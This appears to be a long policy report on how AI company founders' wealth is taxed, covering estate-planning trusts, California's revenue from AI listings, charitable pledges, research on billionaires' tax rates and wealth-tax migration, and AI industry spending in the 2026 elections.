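The best known is the grantor retained annuity trust. The founder puts shares into it for a short term, often two years, and takes back fixed payments worth as much as the original shares plus interest at a rate the government sets. Growth above that rate goes to the heirs free of gift tax. If the founder puts in $100 million of stock, the rate is 5% and the shares grow by 40% a year, the trust returns about $53.8 million each year and leaves some $67 million for the heirs. Giving them that sum directly could have cost nearly $27 million in gift tax.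 If the shares fall, they all go back to the founder, who has lost little except legal fees and can try again.

An even simpler option for founders is to give shares away before they are worth much. A founder who put $5 million of stock into a trust for their children in the company's first years would have used $5 million of the exemption. If that stock is now worth $1 billion, the other $995 million has grown outside the founder's estate.

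But because shares in such a trust are outside the founder's estate, they miss the reset of basis, and the heirs will owe income tax on the old gain if they sell. Many trusts let the founder avoid this by swapping assets. Late in life, the founder puts in cash, possibly borrowed, and takes back the low-basis shares. The cash stays outside the estate, and the shares return to it in time for the reset. The shares are then subject to estate tax, but if the founder borrowed the cash, the debt reduces the estate by the same amount.

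The warning's claim that AI wealth goes "untaxed" is strongest for a founder who combines several of these steps over decades, and much weaker for one who simply holds the shares until death.

### What the listings bring in

In May, the California Department of Finance's *Revenue Estimates* (2026) said the planned listings of SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI might bring in extra revenue, but added nothing to the forecast for them. The department did not know when the companies would list, at what price, or whether employees had stock pay that would become taxable at the IPO. It also noted that more private companies now let employees sell shares before a listing, which leaves less income to be taxed when the company lists.

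Facebook's 2012 listing had raised hopes of enormous tax revenue. According to The Next Web, it brought California $1.3 billion on a valuation of $104 billion. At the same ratio, a listing of Anthropic at $1.5 trillion would have produced nearly $19 billion.

The first real figure is far lower. California's Legislative Analyst's Office, the legislature's nonpartisan budget adviser, estimated that Anthropic's IPO added roughly $1 billion to the income tax that employers withheld for the state in November (reported in Sisney, 2026, *IPO helps state income taxes soar in November*). Total income tax collections that month were $10.7 billion, $2.2 billion above projections.

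California's standard withholding rate on stock pay is 10.23%, so the $1 billion estimate implies that roughly $10 billion of stock became taxable. On this rough calculation, the listing triggered wage tax on only about 4% of the $235 billion in options and other awards that Anthropic's staff held, though some staff live in other states.

Much more tax may follow, because staff will owe wage tax as further units vest and as they exercise nonqualified options, and anyone who sells shares after the lock-ups end will owe tax on the gain. The comparison with Facebook is also unfair to the extent that it compares one month's withholding with a longer period. Before SpaceX listed, the Legislative Analyst's Office said that revenue from its IPO would probably be "less immediate and more unpredictable" than from earlier ones, because it depended on what holders did with their shares.

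Withholding from pay brings in about 70% of California's personal income tax, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office. The office's *California Economy & Taxes Blog* (2026) reported that withholding on technology companies' stock pay alone exceeds $10 billion a year. Much of the public revenue from the AI boom therefore comes from tax withheld from employees' pay, and founders' unsold shares add nothing to it.

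The windfall could also disappear quickly, and Dobler (2026) warned in *Anthropic-IPO* that it makes California's budget more fragile. Yu (2026) reports in *Becerra faces $2 billion budget deficit as potential AI bust looms* that the Legislative Analyst's Office expects a deficit of $2 billion by the end of the 2027–28 fiscal year if the stock market slows, and an annual shortfall of $35 billion a year later if it crashes. These forecasts already assume that the state's higher income tax rates on top earners will continue, because voters had just made them permanent through Proposition 3.

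In February, the Congressional Budget Office, which makes budget projections for Congress, raised its forecast of income tax receipts, partly because it expected higher asset prices to lead people to realise more gains, according to the American Action Forum's *Highlights of CBO's February 2026 Budget and Economic Outlook*. That adjustment covers the whole economy and does not single out the AI listings.

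The California estimate can be used to make a rough federal estimate for Anthropic. If about $10 billion of stock pay became taxable, federal income tax at 37% would come to $3.7 billion, and Medicare tax from staff and the company would add nearly $400 million. A corporate tax deduction would offset some of this revenue, because a company can generally deduct stock pay from its profits when employees pay tax on it. At the 21% corporate rate, a $10 billion deduction would reduce the company's tax by up to $2.1 billion, now or in a later profitable year.

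### Giving shares away

The main alternative to taxing the founders is for them to give the money away. The 80% pledge by Anthropic's co-founders is worth about $111 billion at the offer price. OpenAI's founders have also promised large donations of stock, according to UCLA Law. Dario Amodei takes the campaigners' fear seriously. In a letter earlier this year, he warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society" and said that rich people had a duty to help prevent it, Fore reported.

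A donor who gives shares to charity owes no tax on the gain because a gift is not a sale, and the charity can sell the shares without paying tax either. The donor can also deduct the shares' full market value, including the untaxed gain.

A founder who sold $100 of stock with a basis of zero would pay $23.80 in federal tax and keep $76.20. Giving the stock to charity instead could save the founder up to $35 in tax on other income, because Congress capped the deduction's value at 35 cents per dollar from 2026. With the full saving, the founder would end up about $41 worse off than by selling, and the public would cover the other $59 of the gift through lost tax.

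The deduction matters much less for a gift as large as a founder's pledge, where the main benefit is avoiding tax on the gain. Donors can deduct gifts of appreciated stock only up to 30% of their income in a year, or 20% if the stock goes to a private foundation, and can carry the rest forward for five more years. A founder who gave $16 billion of a $20 billion stake would need at least $53 billion of income over six years to deduct it all, so most of the deduction would expire.

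Members of Congress have complained about that loss, UCLA Law reports, as part of a wider debate over how to oversee tax-exempt organisations. The federal tax on the gain from $111 billion of stock would be about $26 billion. But the Treasury loses that money only if the founders would otherwise have sold. If they would have held the shares until death, the gain would have escaped income tax anyway, and the Treasury would instead lose estate tax, which could have come to some $44 billion without any estate planning.

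Other shareholders may also pay for some of the donations. Weinberg, in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, reported that the figures Anthropic showed prospective investors included a non-cash expense linked to charitable giving.

Founders who pledge shares to charity still own them until they transfer them. Even after the transfer, the money may not be spent on charitable work right away. A private foundation generally has to distribute only about 5% of its assets a year. A donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which the donor recommends grants, has no minimum. In both cases the donor gets the tax benefit when the shares are transferred.

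The harder dispute is over whether giving away wealth disperses power. The argument that it does rests partly on law. A charity may not support or oppose candidates, and private foundations face steep penalties for most lobbying. Once founders have given $111 billion to these organisations, they cannot take it back, and it cannot legally go to a super PAC. If the money goes to thousands of hospitals, schools and health programmes run by other people, the founders lose most of their control over it.

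The opposing view is that the donor still decides what society gets. A founder can sit on the board of their own foundation, vote the shares it holds and choose which research, think tanks and university centres to support. Taxes go to elected governments, which have to answer to voters for how they spend the money.

This objection is strongest in AI policy. Some people who want AI development to stop fear that money from Anthropic's founders and staff will fund technical safety research, much of it done alongside AI companies, and make the whole field less willing to oppose those companies. This could happen without any instructions, because researchers who depend on a few donors can guess which work will get funded. Others who share the concern still think the research is worth funding, and would rather see smaller donors switch to political advocacy.

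Founders can also give stock to social welfare groups, which may lobby without limit and spend some of their money on elections, often without naming their donors. Unlike gifts to charities, these gifts earn no income tax deduction, but they are exempt from gift tax and the donor avoids tax on the gain. The electronics manufacturer Barre Seid gave a company worth about $1.6 billion to a conservative political group, the Marble Freedom Trust, in this way. A founder who did the same with AI stock would have more to spend on politics than one who sold the shares and paid the tax first.

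A founder who gave 80% of a $20 billion stake to ordinary charities would still keep $4 billion, about 22 times the AI industry's $180 million in political giving ahead of the midterms.

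## What tax records show about billionaires and wealth taxes

US law lets founders postpone income tax for decades, but only tax records can show how much the very rich gain from this. Those records are mostly confidential, and the researchers who have used them disagree about what counts as income. Their estimates of the richest Americans' effective tax rate (tax paid divided by income) range from 3.4% to 38%.

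### One founder, five tax rates

Suppose a founder's shares in a listed company rise by $990 million in a year. The founder sells nothing, receives no dividends and pays about $4 million in personal tax on a $10 million salary. The company pays $18 million in corporate tax on the founder's $90 million portion of its profit.

| Income counted | Taxes counted | Effective tax rate |
|---|---|---|
| Salary: $10 million | Personal: $4 million | 40% |
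| Salary and portion of profit: $100 million | Personal: $4 million | 4% |
| Salary and portion of profit: $100 million | Personal and corporate: $22 million | 22% |
| Salary and rise in share price: $1 billion | Personal: $4 million | 0.4% |
| Salary and rise in share price: $1 billion | Personal and corporate: $22 million | 2.2% |

Counting unrealised gains as income lowers the tax rate, and counting corporate tax raises it. Both choices are defensible. The founder is $990 million richer and could borrow against the shares, though the gain may vanish next year. The company pays the corporate tax, but the money would otherwise have belonged to its owners.

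### Estimates for the richest Americans

In 2021 the investigative news organisation ProPublica obtained leaked tax returns of the very rich. Its article *The Secret IRS Files* compared the federal income tax that the 25 richest Americans paid with the growth in their wealth, as estimated by Forbes magazine. From 2014 to 2018 their wealth grew by $401 billion and they paid $13.6 billion in tax, or 3.4% of that growth, which the reporters called their "true tax rate". They reported $86 billion of income on their returns. ProPublica's *You May Be Paying a Higher Tax Rate Than a Billionaire* put their tax at 15.8% of that income.

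The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that these 25 people were unusual, because the top 0.001% of taxpayers paid an average of 22.9%. But that group consists of the people who report the most income, and the wealthiest Americans often report little income relative to their wealth. Warren Buffett, one of the richest people in the world, reported $11.6 million in 2015, too little to put him among the top 14,000 households by income.

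The Buffett example comes from *What Is the Average Federal Individual Income Tax Rate on the Wealthiest Americans?* (2021) by Leiserson and Yagan, two economists in the Biden White House. They had no individual tax returns, so they started from published totals for the 400 families with the highest reported incomes. They multiplied those families' tax by 0.63 because the 400 wealthiest families report less income than the 400 with the highest incomes. This gave $149 billion in federal income tax for 2010 to 2018. They divided that by $1.82 trillion, the growth in the 400 largest fortunes plus some of the taxes paid, and got an average tax rate of 8.2%.

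The estimate's weak point is the 0.63, which comes from a survey that excludes the 400 richest people. Other plausible values for that figure put the rate between about 6% and 12%. The estimate also leaves out corporate tax, which turned out to matter a great deal.

Yagan later used actual tax records in *How Much Tax Do US Billionaires Pay?* (Balkir, Saez and colleagues, 2025). The paper used names, birth dates and states to match 98% of the people on Forbes's lists of the 400 richest Americans from 2010 to 2020 to their tax returns. It also linked many of them to the returns of businesses they owned.

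The main measure, economic income, is a person's pay, their portion of business profits (whether or not the business pays them out) and half of their realised capital gains. It leaves out the rise in value of unsold shares. The taxes counted include federal, state, local and foreign taxes, with corporate tax assigned entirely to the owners.

On this measure, the 400 richest paid 23.8% from 2018 to 2020, compared with 30.2% for the whole population. The richest 100 paid 22%. The team estimates about 45% for people with very high pay, but it got that figure by adding up the top tax rates on wages, not from tax returns.

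Personal income and payroll taxes came to 11% of the 400's economic income, and corporate tax added almost 9 percentage points. Their listed companies paid out 19% of pre-tax profits as dividends. Many of their private businesses reported losses for tax purposes but profits in their accounts, largely because tax law let them deduct investments immediately.

The gap with the rest of the population is recent. The 400 richest paid about 30% from 2010 to 2017, close to the national average, before Congress cut the corporate tax rate from 35% to 21%.

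The estate tax made little difference. When unmarried members of the 400 died, their estates paid about 7% of their Forbes wealth in tax. For a founder with $20 billion, that would be $1.4 billion instead of the $8 billion due without planning. The estates reported only 39% of the wealth Forbes had estimated, then deducted more than half of that, mostly for gifts to charity.

The claim that billionaires pay less than the average American depends on measuring taxes as a share of economic income. When Balkir and colleagues instead measured taxes as a share of growth in wealth plus taxes, the 400 richest paid 21.2% from 2010 to 2019, almost the same as the population's 21.5%. The 400's total taxes were 57% of the income on their personal tax returns from 2018 to 2020, compared with 44% for the population. This comparison overstates the 400's relative tax rate because it counts corporate tax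 but leaves out most of the profits on which companies paid it.

### Splinter's objections and the replies

David Splinter, an economist at Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation, recalculated the tax rate for the 400 richest Americans and got 38%. That is 13 percentage points above the rate for the whole population, according to his summary in Marginal Revolution's *David Splinter on how much tax billionaires pay* (2025). The Cato Institute describes his three main corrections.

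The largest adjustment adds 8 points to the estimated tax rate. Forbes often credits one person with a fortune that siblings and children share and report on separate tax returns. Dividing one relative's taxes by the whole family's income makes the rate look too low. This is a serious objection for inherited fortunes, but it matters less for founders who still hold their own shares.

Another 3 points come from state and local taxes. Splinter argues that federal returns have missed more than half of these taxes since Congress limited the deduction for them in 2017. Saez and Zucman, on the other side of the debate, gave his point some support in a later paper on California, where they added back a state tax that businesses pay on their owners' behalf and that personal tax statistics omit.

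The last 3 points come from removing some capital gains that Splinter considers double-counted. Balkir and colleagues had tested a similar change and found that the rate barely changed when they removed both those gains and the tax on them. The correction therefore seems to depend on removing the gains but keeping the tax on them.

Splinter also lowers the average for everyone else from 30% to 25%. He counts benefits such as Social Security as income and subtracts refundable tax credits from the taxes people pay. By his count, middle-income Americans pay 18%, according to the Economist column *Some billionaires pay too little tax* (2026). Zucman told the magazine that Splinter had made mistakes. In *Why do billionaires pay much less tax than the average American*, Zucman argued that treating benefits as negative taxes is problematic and would barely change the middle class's rate.

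Their disagreement predates the billionaire figures. Splinter and Gerald Auten had concluded that the top 1%'s share of after-tax income has hardly grown since 1980, which Piketty, Saez and Zucman dispute.

Others object to using economic income as the measure. The Tax Foundation, which generally favours lower taxes, argues that profits a company keeps are not yet its owners' taxable income, and that counting them greatly overstates what the rich earn. But anyone who leaves out those profits should also leave out the corporate tax on them. The Cato Institute did this and got a tax rate of 30% for the billionaires before Splinter's corrections and about 41% after.

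Cato also argues that workers bear at least half of the corporate tax through lower wages. If they do, the billionaires' own rate is lower than Balkir and colleagues estimated, which would strengthen their conclusion. Cato's better objection is that when a business deducts an investment immediately, it only postpones some of the tax, so rates for 2018 to 2020 may look unusually low.

Counting charitable gifts as taxes raises the rate to 35% on Balkir and colleagues' figures and 59% on Splinter's, though donors, unlike taxpayers, choose where the money goes.

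Researchers disagree about whether billionaires pay a higher or lower tax rate than the average American, but both sides find that the wealthiest people pay a lower rate than the highest earners. Even Splinter's estimate of 38% for the 400 wealthiest is below his 45% for the top 0.01% by income.

### Founders who hold one listed stock

*California Billionaires* (Boll, Saez and Zucman, 2026) provides the most relevant evidence for AI founders. It uses public filings, not tax returns, to follow four people whose wealth is almost entirely stock in companies they founded or run: Larry Page and Sergey Brin of Google's parent Alphabet, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

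From 2019 to 2025, the four gained $723 billion on their company shares. They realised $11.8 billion in taxable capital gains, or 1.6% of the increase, and gave away $17.4 billion of stock. Including corporate tax, they paid 19.5% of their economic income in tax, compared with 31.4% for the whole population. The same taxes equalled only 3.8% of their gains in wealth. In three of the seven years, Page and Brin sold no Alphabet shares, received no dividends and took salaries of $1 each. Their portions of Alphabet's profits in those years came to about $10 billion each.

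Saez gave unpaid advice on California's billionaire tax, so he has a stake in the debate. But the figures for company insiders are less open to dispute than those for the 400, because insiders must disclose their trades and the market sets the share price.

An AI company that makes no profit would have none to count as its founder's economic income. A founder who earned a salary and sold no shares could therefore appear to pay an ordinary tax rate while growing billions of dollars richer. The competing estimates that billionaires pay 24% or 38% would both leave out most of that founder's fortune.

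### How much the rich borrow

Fox and Liscow (2024), in *How Much Do Unrealized Gains and Borrowing Reduce the Income Taxes of the Rich?*, tested how well "buy, borrow, die" describes the wealthiest 1% of Americans. They added each year's new unrealised gains to taxable income and found that income tax applied to only 60% of the total.

Borrowing explained little of this. In the later version quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Role of Unrealized Gains and Borrowing in the Taxation of the Rich* (2025), new borrowing was 1% to 2% of that wider income each year. By these figures, unrealised gains were at least 20 times as large as new loans. Most rich people took in more cash than they spent, so they had little need to borrow. Fox and Liscow call the main strategy "buy, save, die".

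The top 1% includes many people with far less than a billion dollars, and a few heavy borrowers, such as Elon Musk, may not be visible in an average. But the four Californians also borrowed little against their shares. Only Zuckerberg pledged stock as security, and the $3.1 billion he pledged over seven years equaled 0.4% of the four's combined gains. Boll and colleagues estimate that taxing such borrowing would raise the four's personal income tax by about 20%, but their tax would still be tiny compared with their wealth.

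Founders avoid tax mainly by keeping their shares. Loans are a convenience for those who want to spend more than they receive, so a tax on loans would miss most of the untaxed gains.

### How people respond to wealth taxes

People can respond to a wealth tax by saving less, moving away or reporting less wealth than they have. All three reduce revenue, but only the first two are real changes in what people do.

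Some of the best evidence on reported wealth comes from Denmark, which in 1989 began cutting its top wealth tax rate from 2.2% to 1% and also raised the threshold for married couples. Katrine Jakobsen, Kristian Jakobsen, Henrik Kleven and Gabriel Zucman (2020) compared couples who gained from the new threshold with similarly wealthy single people. Among the very rich, they compared people who gained from the lower rate with others whose tax bills were already limited by a cap on total taxes. Taxable wealth grew faster for those who got the tax cut, especially among the very rich.

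Jakobsen, Kleven and colleagues (2025) used those results in *Taxing Top Wealth* to calculate that governments lose 54 cents for every extra dollar a wealth tax raises because people save less, invest differently, or avoid or evade the tax. The figure does not separate lower saving from lower reporting.

The response in Switzerland was much larger. Swiss cantons set their own wealth taxes, and Marius Brülhart and colleagues (2022) compared cantons as their rates diverged. They found that a tax one percentage point higher reduced reported wealth by 43%. Using records from two cantons, one of which had cut its rate much more than the other, they estimated that about a quarter of the response came from people moving and about a fifth from house prices. Extra saving explained little of the rest, and most of it probably came from changes in what people chose to report. Swiss banks do not send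 the tax authorities details of residents' accounts, so hiding money is easier than in Denmark.

Madrid charged no wealth tax after other Spanish regions brought theirs back, and its number of wealthy taxpayers rose by 7.5% relative to those regions. But Boll and colleagues point out that some Spaniards use second homes to claim residence where they do not live, so some of the taxpayers Madrid gained may not have moved there.

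### Who moves abroad

Jakobsen and colleagues studied what happened when a new Swedish government unexpectedly abolished the country's 1.5% wealth tax in 2007. They compared the richest 2% of households, who had paid the tax, with households without enough wealth to owe it. After the repeal, wealthy people became 30% less likely to leave Sweden.

This made little difference to the total because so few had been leaving each year. The researchers estimate that raising a wealth tax by one percentage point eventually reduces the number of wealthy taxpayers by about 2%. Earlier Danish reforms gave similar results. Departures cost 22 cents for every extra dollar raised, less than half the loss from changes in saving and reporting.

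When an owner left Sweden, employment in their businesses fell by a third, mainly because some firms closed. But other Swedish firms absorbed 45% of the closed ones, and most workers suffered little lasting loss. Overall, raising the wealth tax by one percentage point reduced national employment by 0.02%.

Norway's recent experience looks much worse for wealth taxes. In 2022 a new government raised the rate from 0.85% to 1.1% on wealth above 20 million kroner (about $2 million) and also raised the tax on dividends. Blandhol (2025), in *Curbing Tax Flight*, compared households worth more than 100 million kroner with those worth 15 to 25 million, whose average wealth tax rate barely changed. The share of the richer group leaving Norway each year rose from 0.2% to more than 2%. All the households that left that year had together paid about 2.3% of the country's wealth tax in 2021.

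These moves were real, since a person counts as living abroad only if they spend fewer than 61 days a year in Norway and neither they nor their close family own a home there. Firms whose owners left also lost 12.6% of their revenue compared with firms whose owners stayed.

The jump was more than 40 times as large as Sweden's response per percentage point of wealth tax. The dividend tax may explain part of the difference, and some people may have feared further increases or brought forward moves they had already planned. Norway also has a treaty that ends a person's Norwegian tax liability on the day they move to Switzerland.

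Blandhol used a model to project that the reform would eventually reduce wealth tax revenue by more than 80%. This projection depends heavily on the rush of departures continuing, and the data cover only the first year after the increase. In the model, a 1% tax on the value of departing owners' firms would keep many of those owners in the country and raise national output.

### What carries over to AI founders

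A founder whose wealth is in one listed stock has fewer ways to under-report it than the people in the Swiss and Danish studies. The stock has a market price every trading day, and directors, senior executives and anyone with at least 5% of the company must disclose their holdings. But each of Anthropic's founders held less than 2% of its shares, so one who left the board and management might no longer have to report sales publicly.

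Billionaires could not easily avoid a federal tax by moving. US citizens owe federal tax wherever they live, and wealthy people who give up their citizenship generally pay tax on their unrealised gains. The European evidence is therefore mainly relevant to state taxes, which a founder can avoid by moving to Texas or Florida.

The closest American evidence concerns state estate taxes. According to Boll and colleagues, Enrico Moretti and Daniel Wilson (2023) found that these taxes reduce by 35% the number of the 400 richest Americans who die in a state. Younger billionaires responded less, perhaps because they still had companies to run, as most AI founders do.

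None of these studies looks separately at founders who are about to take a company public. These founders have an unusually strong reason to move before the listing, because their shares may soon be worth far more and the new state may not tax a later sale. Many business owners in the Scandinavian studies had less to gain by moving. Sweden exempted holdings of more than 25% in private companies, and Norway taxes private shares on their book value, which for a young technology company can be a small fraction of what investors would pay.

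The average responses also come from thousands of households, whereas a few people hold much of the billionaire wealth in California. In July 2026, Page, Brin, Zuckerberg and Huang held 41% of the wealth of the state's 250 billionaires. If one of them leaves, the state loses far more of its tax base than the 2% Jakobsen and colleagues found. Page has reportedly spent most of his time in Florida since late December 2025.

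A founder who leaves the state keeps their shares and voting rights, and can still spend just as much on national politics. A state tax that drove founders away would cost the state revenue without reducing their influence over federal AI rules.

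## What AI companies and their investors spent on the 2026 elections

The Campaign Legal Center counted over $180 million in contributions from AI companies and a few wealthy people to political groups ahead of the November 2026 elections. AI super PACs spent much less than that on the elections for Congress, with $79 million going to races for 68 House and Senate seats (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). They spent most of it before November (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*).

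The $79 million figure comes from Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the technology writer Molly White. It counts what super PACs report spending, mostly on adverts, to support or oppose candidates for Congress. It leaves out salaries, unspent money and state elections. *Paying for Power*, from the newsletter The Reform Compass, reports that Meta, the owner of Facebook, has more than $65 million in at least four super PACs of its own, which work mainly on state races.

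The dark money group Innovation Council is behind what Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* describes as a $100 million effort by Donald Trump's allies. The group does not have to disclose how much it has raised or spent until it files an annual report with the tax authorities, but adverts in federal races leave a public record.

Totals for money raised vary more than totals for money spent. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that by mid-August, AI-focused groups had raised $107 million and spent $55.5 million on federal races. Two months earlier, *Tracking Big Tech's AI Super PACs*, by Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns against the industry's political spending, reported over $237 million raised and about $54 million spent. Tech Oversight presumably counted more committees, including some that work on state races.

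Adding the cryptocurrency industry roughly triples the spending. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) puts the two industries' combined total at $250 million, about $170 million of it from crypto. Crypto groups spent $64 million on the Ohio Senate race alone, nearly as much as AI super PACs spent on all their races. Some donors fund both industries' groups, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, a main backer of both Fairshake, the largest crypto network, and the largest AI network.

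These totals also exclude Elon Musk, the biggest donor who owns an AI company. *AI Billionaires Are Flooding Money Into Politics to Influence Elections* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he put more than $445 million into Republican campaigns ahead of the midterms. That is more than five times what all the AI super PACs spent and more than the $378 million campaign against California's billionaire tax, but only about 0.06% of the value of his SpaceX stake at the company's target valuation. Musk gave to Republicans in general, so nobody can say how much of the money, if any, was meant to shape AI rules.

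### The two networks and their donors

Leading the Future, the largest AI political network, launched in August 2025. It wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state AI laws. Its super PAC Think Big supports Democrats, and another, American Mission, supports Republicans. Late in the campaign it added Building the Future, which supports candidates who favour data centres.

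The network had raised $80.8 million, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page of White's tracker. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million between them. Four people therefore supplied 93% of the money, and their $75 million nearly equals what all AI super PACs spent on federal races. (Some reports give higher totals, such as Landymore's $140 million, which may include pledges or money for the network's dark money group, Build American AI.)

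This strongly supports the campaigners' claim that a few insiders can pay for a national political operation. But none of the four needed a stock market listing to do it. Andreessen and Horowitz were already very rich, and the Brockmans donated while OpenAI was still private.

Public First, a network that wants stronger safeguards, launched a few months later to counter Leading the Future. Its main super PACs are Jobs and Democracy, which supports Democrats, and Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans. By 1 December, Jobs and Democracy had spent $18.5 million and Defending Our Values had spent $7.9 million, according to *Jobs and Democracy PAC* and *Defending Our Values PAC*, two pages in a tracker run by Transformer, a publication on AI politics.

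| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Largest known donors | Andreessen, Horowitz, the Brockmans | Anthropic, Dario Amodei, Anthropic staff |
| Spent on federal races | $37.6 million | $26.4 million |
| State AI laws | Override them with one national framework | Keep them unless Congress passes adequate safeguards |
| Federal regulation | Light | Stronger safety and transparency rules |

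Other groups account for the remaining $15 million or so. They include Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group, and Guardrails Alliance, which describes itself as workers and activists who want stronger AI rules.

Anthropic announced in February that it would give $20 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit behind the Public First network. According to the public radio station WYSU (2026), the company said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while "vast resources" went to groups that oppose more regulation. Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the money on elections, according to Sledge. That condition has limited practical effect, because a gift that pays for a nonprofit's staff and policy campaigns frees other donations for election adverts.

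Public First Action said in June that it had raised $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Apart from Anthropic, its backers are mostly anonymous. By the end of September it had passed about $23 million to two super PACs, Jobs and Democracy and Defending Our Values, which was around four-fifths of what they had raised. Public First Action's network wants more transparency from AI companies, but it is less open about its own donors than Leading the Future's super PACs are.

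Leading the Future has been secretive about where its money goes. In May the Campaign Legal Center filed a complaint with the Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law. It alleged that Think Big and American Mission had sent more than 90% of their spending, over $10 million, to two Delaware companies registered on the same day with mail centres as their addresses, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026). The Center says this illegally conceals which firms make the adverts. By late October the sum routed through such companies had passed $30 million, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's analysis.

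Anthropic's insiders have given fairly little under their own names. Dario Amodei gave $1 million to the Public First super PACs, and staff gave about $2.2 million, mostly in June, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*. The staff gifts equal about 0.001% of the value of employees' options and share awards, which were worth $235 billion at the offer price. They gave months before the listing, when their shares were much harder to sell, so these figures are a poor guide to what they might give in 2028.

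The two networks spent heavily against each other, at least on state laws, which weakens the idea that AI money pushes politics in one direction. White told WYSU that their antagonism "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". But even if the networks were evenly matched, people with a financial interest in AI would still be paying for much of the debate. Neither network campaigned for the freeze on AI development that some of the November protesters wanted.

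### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics suggest that Anthropic supports regulation because it would help the company's business, according to Citation Needed. This is an accusation of regulatory capture, in which an industry gets the government to write rules that protect it instead of the public. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made the accusation publicly in October 2025. The usual argument is that a fixed cost, such as a $5 million safety audit, is trivial for a company with billions in revenue but could bankrupt a start-up.

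Amodei replied that month that harming start-ups would make no sense because they are among Anthropic's most important customers. He also pointed out that SB 53, a California AI safety law Anthropic had supported, exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million.

The exemption answers the claim about start-ups well. It answers less well the suspicion that a large company might favour rules that match what it already does, so that the extra costs fall mainly on its large rivals. One test would be whether Anthropic also supports rules that would cost it a lot of money or delay its products.

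Leading the Future's backers also have a financial interest in their position, because light regulation would save money for OpenAI and the companies in Andreessen Horowitz's portfolio. Both sides have something to gain, but that doesn't settle which rules would be better for everyone else.

### Where the money went and who won

The table lists most of the contests where AI groups spent large sums, and some close races where they spent less. The figures come from White's and Transformer's trackers and from White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

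| Contest | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | $15 million for Alex Bores (Public First), $8.2 million against (Leading the Future) | Bores lost to Micah Lasher |
| South Carolina Senate | $5.2 million for Republican Darline Graham (Leading the Future) | Graham lost to Annie Andrews |
| North Carolina 4th District, Democratic primary | $1.6 million for Valerie Foushee (Public First) | Foushee won |
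| Illinois 2nd District, Democratic primary | $1.4 million for Jesse Jackson Jr. (Leading the Future) | Jackson lost |
| Illinois 8th District, Democratic primary | $1.1 million for Melissa Bean (Leading the Future) | Bean won |
| Michigan Senate | $1 million for Republican Mike Rogers (Alliance for a Better Future) | Rogers lost to Abdul El-Sayed |
| Alabama 2nd District | $960,000 for Republican Rhett Marques in the primary (Public First) | Marques won the primary, then lost to Shomari Figures |
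| Maine Senate | $810,000 for Republican Susan Collins (Alliance for a Better Future) | Collins lost to Troy Jackson |
| Colorado 8th District | $600,000 against Republican Gabe Evans (Public First) | Evans lost to Manny Rutinel |
| North Carolina 1st District | $509,000 for Republican Laurie Buckhout in the primary (Leading the Future), $612,000 against her in the general election (Guardrails Alliance) | Buckhout lost to Don Davis |

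In Colorado, Rutinel also received $977,000 of support in the primary from You Can Push Back, a super PAC funded by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen. The group works mainly on AI regulation, which shows how hard it is to separate crypto money from AI money.

AI super PACs spent nearly 30% of their money on the contest over Bores, a member of New York's state legislature who had co-written the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. Leading the Future set out to keep him out of Congress, and he lost in June. But the side supporting him had spent almost twice as much, and Lasher, who beat him, also campaigned on AI safety, so it is difficult to say that the industry bought the seat. Bores told The Intercept, the news site that published Sledge's analysis, that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

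By July, 25 of the 28 candidates that Leading the Future supported had won their primaries, two had not yet faced voters, and only Jackson had lost, according to a CNBC article that the Office of Rep. Lieu republished. Every candidate Public First supported except Bores had also won.

Such win rates can be misleading, because a group can raise its rate by giving small sums to candidates who are certain to win. White shows this with Fairshake, whose strategy Leading the Future copied. In decided races, Fairshake's candidates won all 74 in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Fairshake spent about half of its money supporting candidates who lost.

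Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats. About half of the total went to Graham's Senate campaign in South Carolina, the only competitive race on which it spent heavily.

The adverts often had little to do with AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that in Texas, American Mission spent about $372,000 on an advert that called the Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior" and mentioned technology only in terms of investment to "defeat China". He won the nomination. In the Illinois primaries, AI and crypto groups promised voters resistance to Trump and support for liberal policies, according to Fortune (2026). Gober's win is therefore weak evidence of what Texans think about AI rules, though he may still feel indebted to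 those who helped him.

### Did the spending backfire?

In the closest races in November, most Republicans supported by either AI network lost, Stan reported, citing Fortune's tally. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts", although candidates it had supported also lost. By White's count, the side backed by crypto and AI groups lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning. But crypto money spent in Ohio made up $64 million of the $74.7 million these groups spent on the losing side.

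AI money appears to have become a liability. In South Carolina, Andrews called her opponent "Data Center Darline". On election day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. Leading the Future had begun losing donors before the vote, according to Cedar News' *Losing donors and under fire, AI industry super PAC retreats* (2026). Even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

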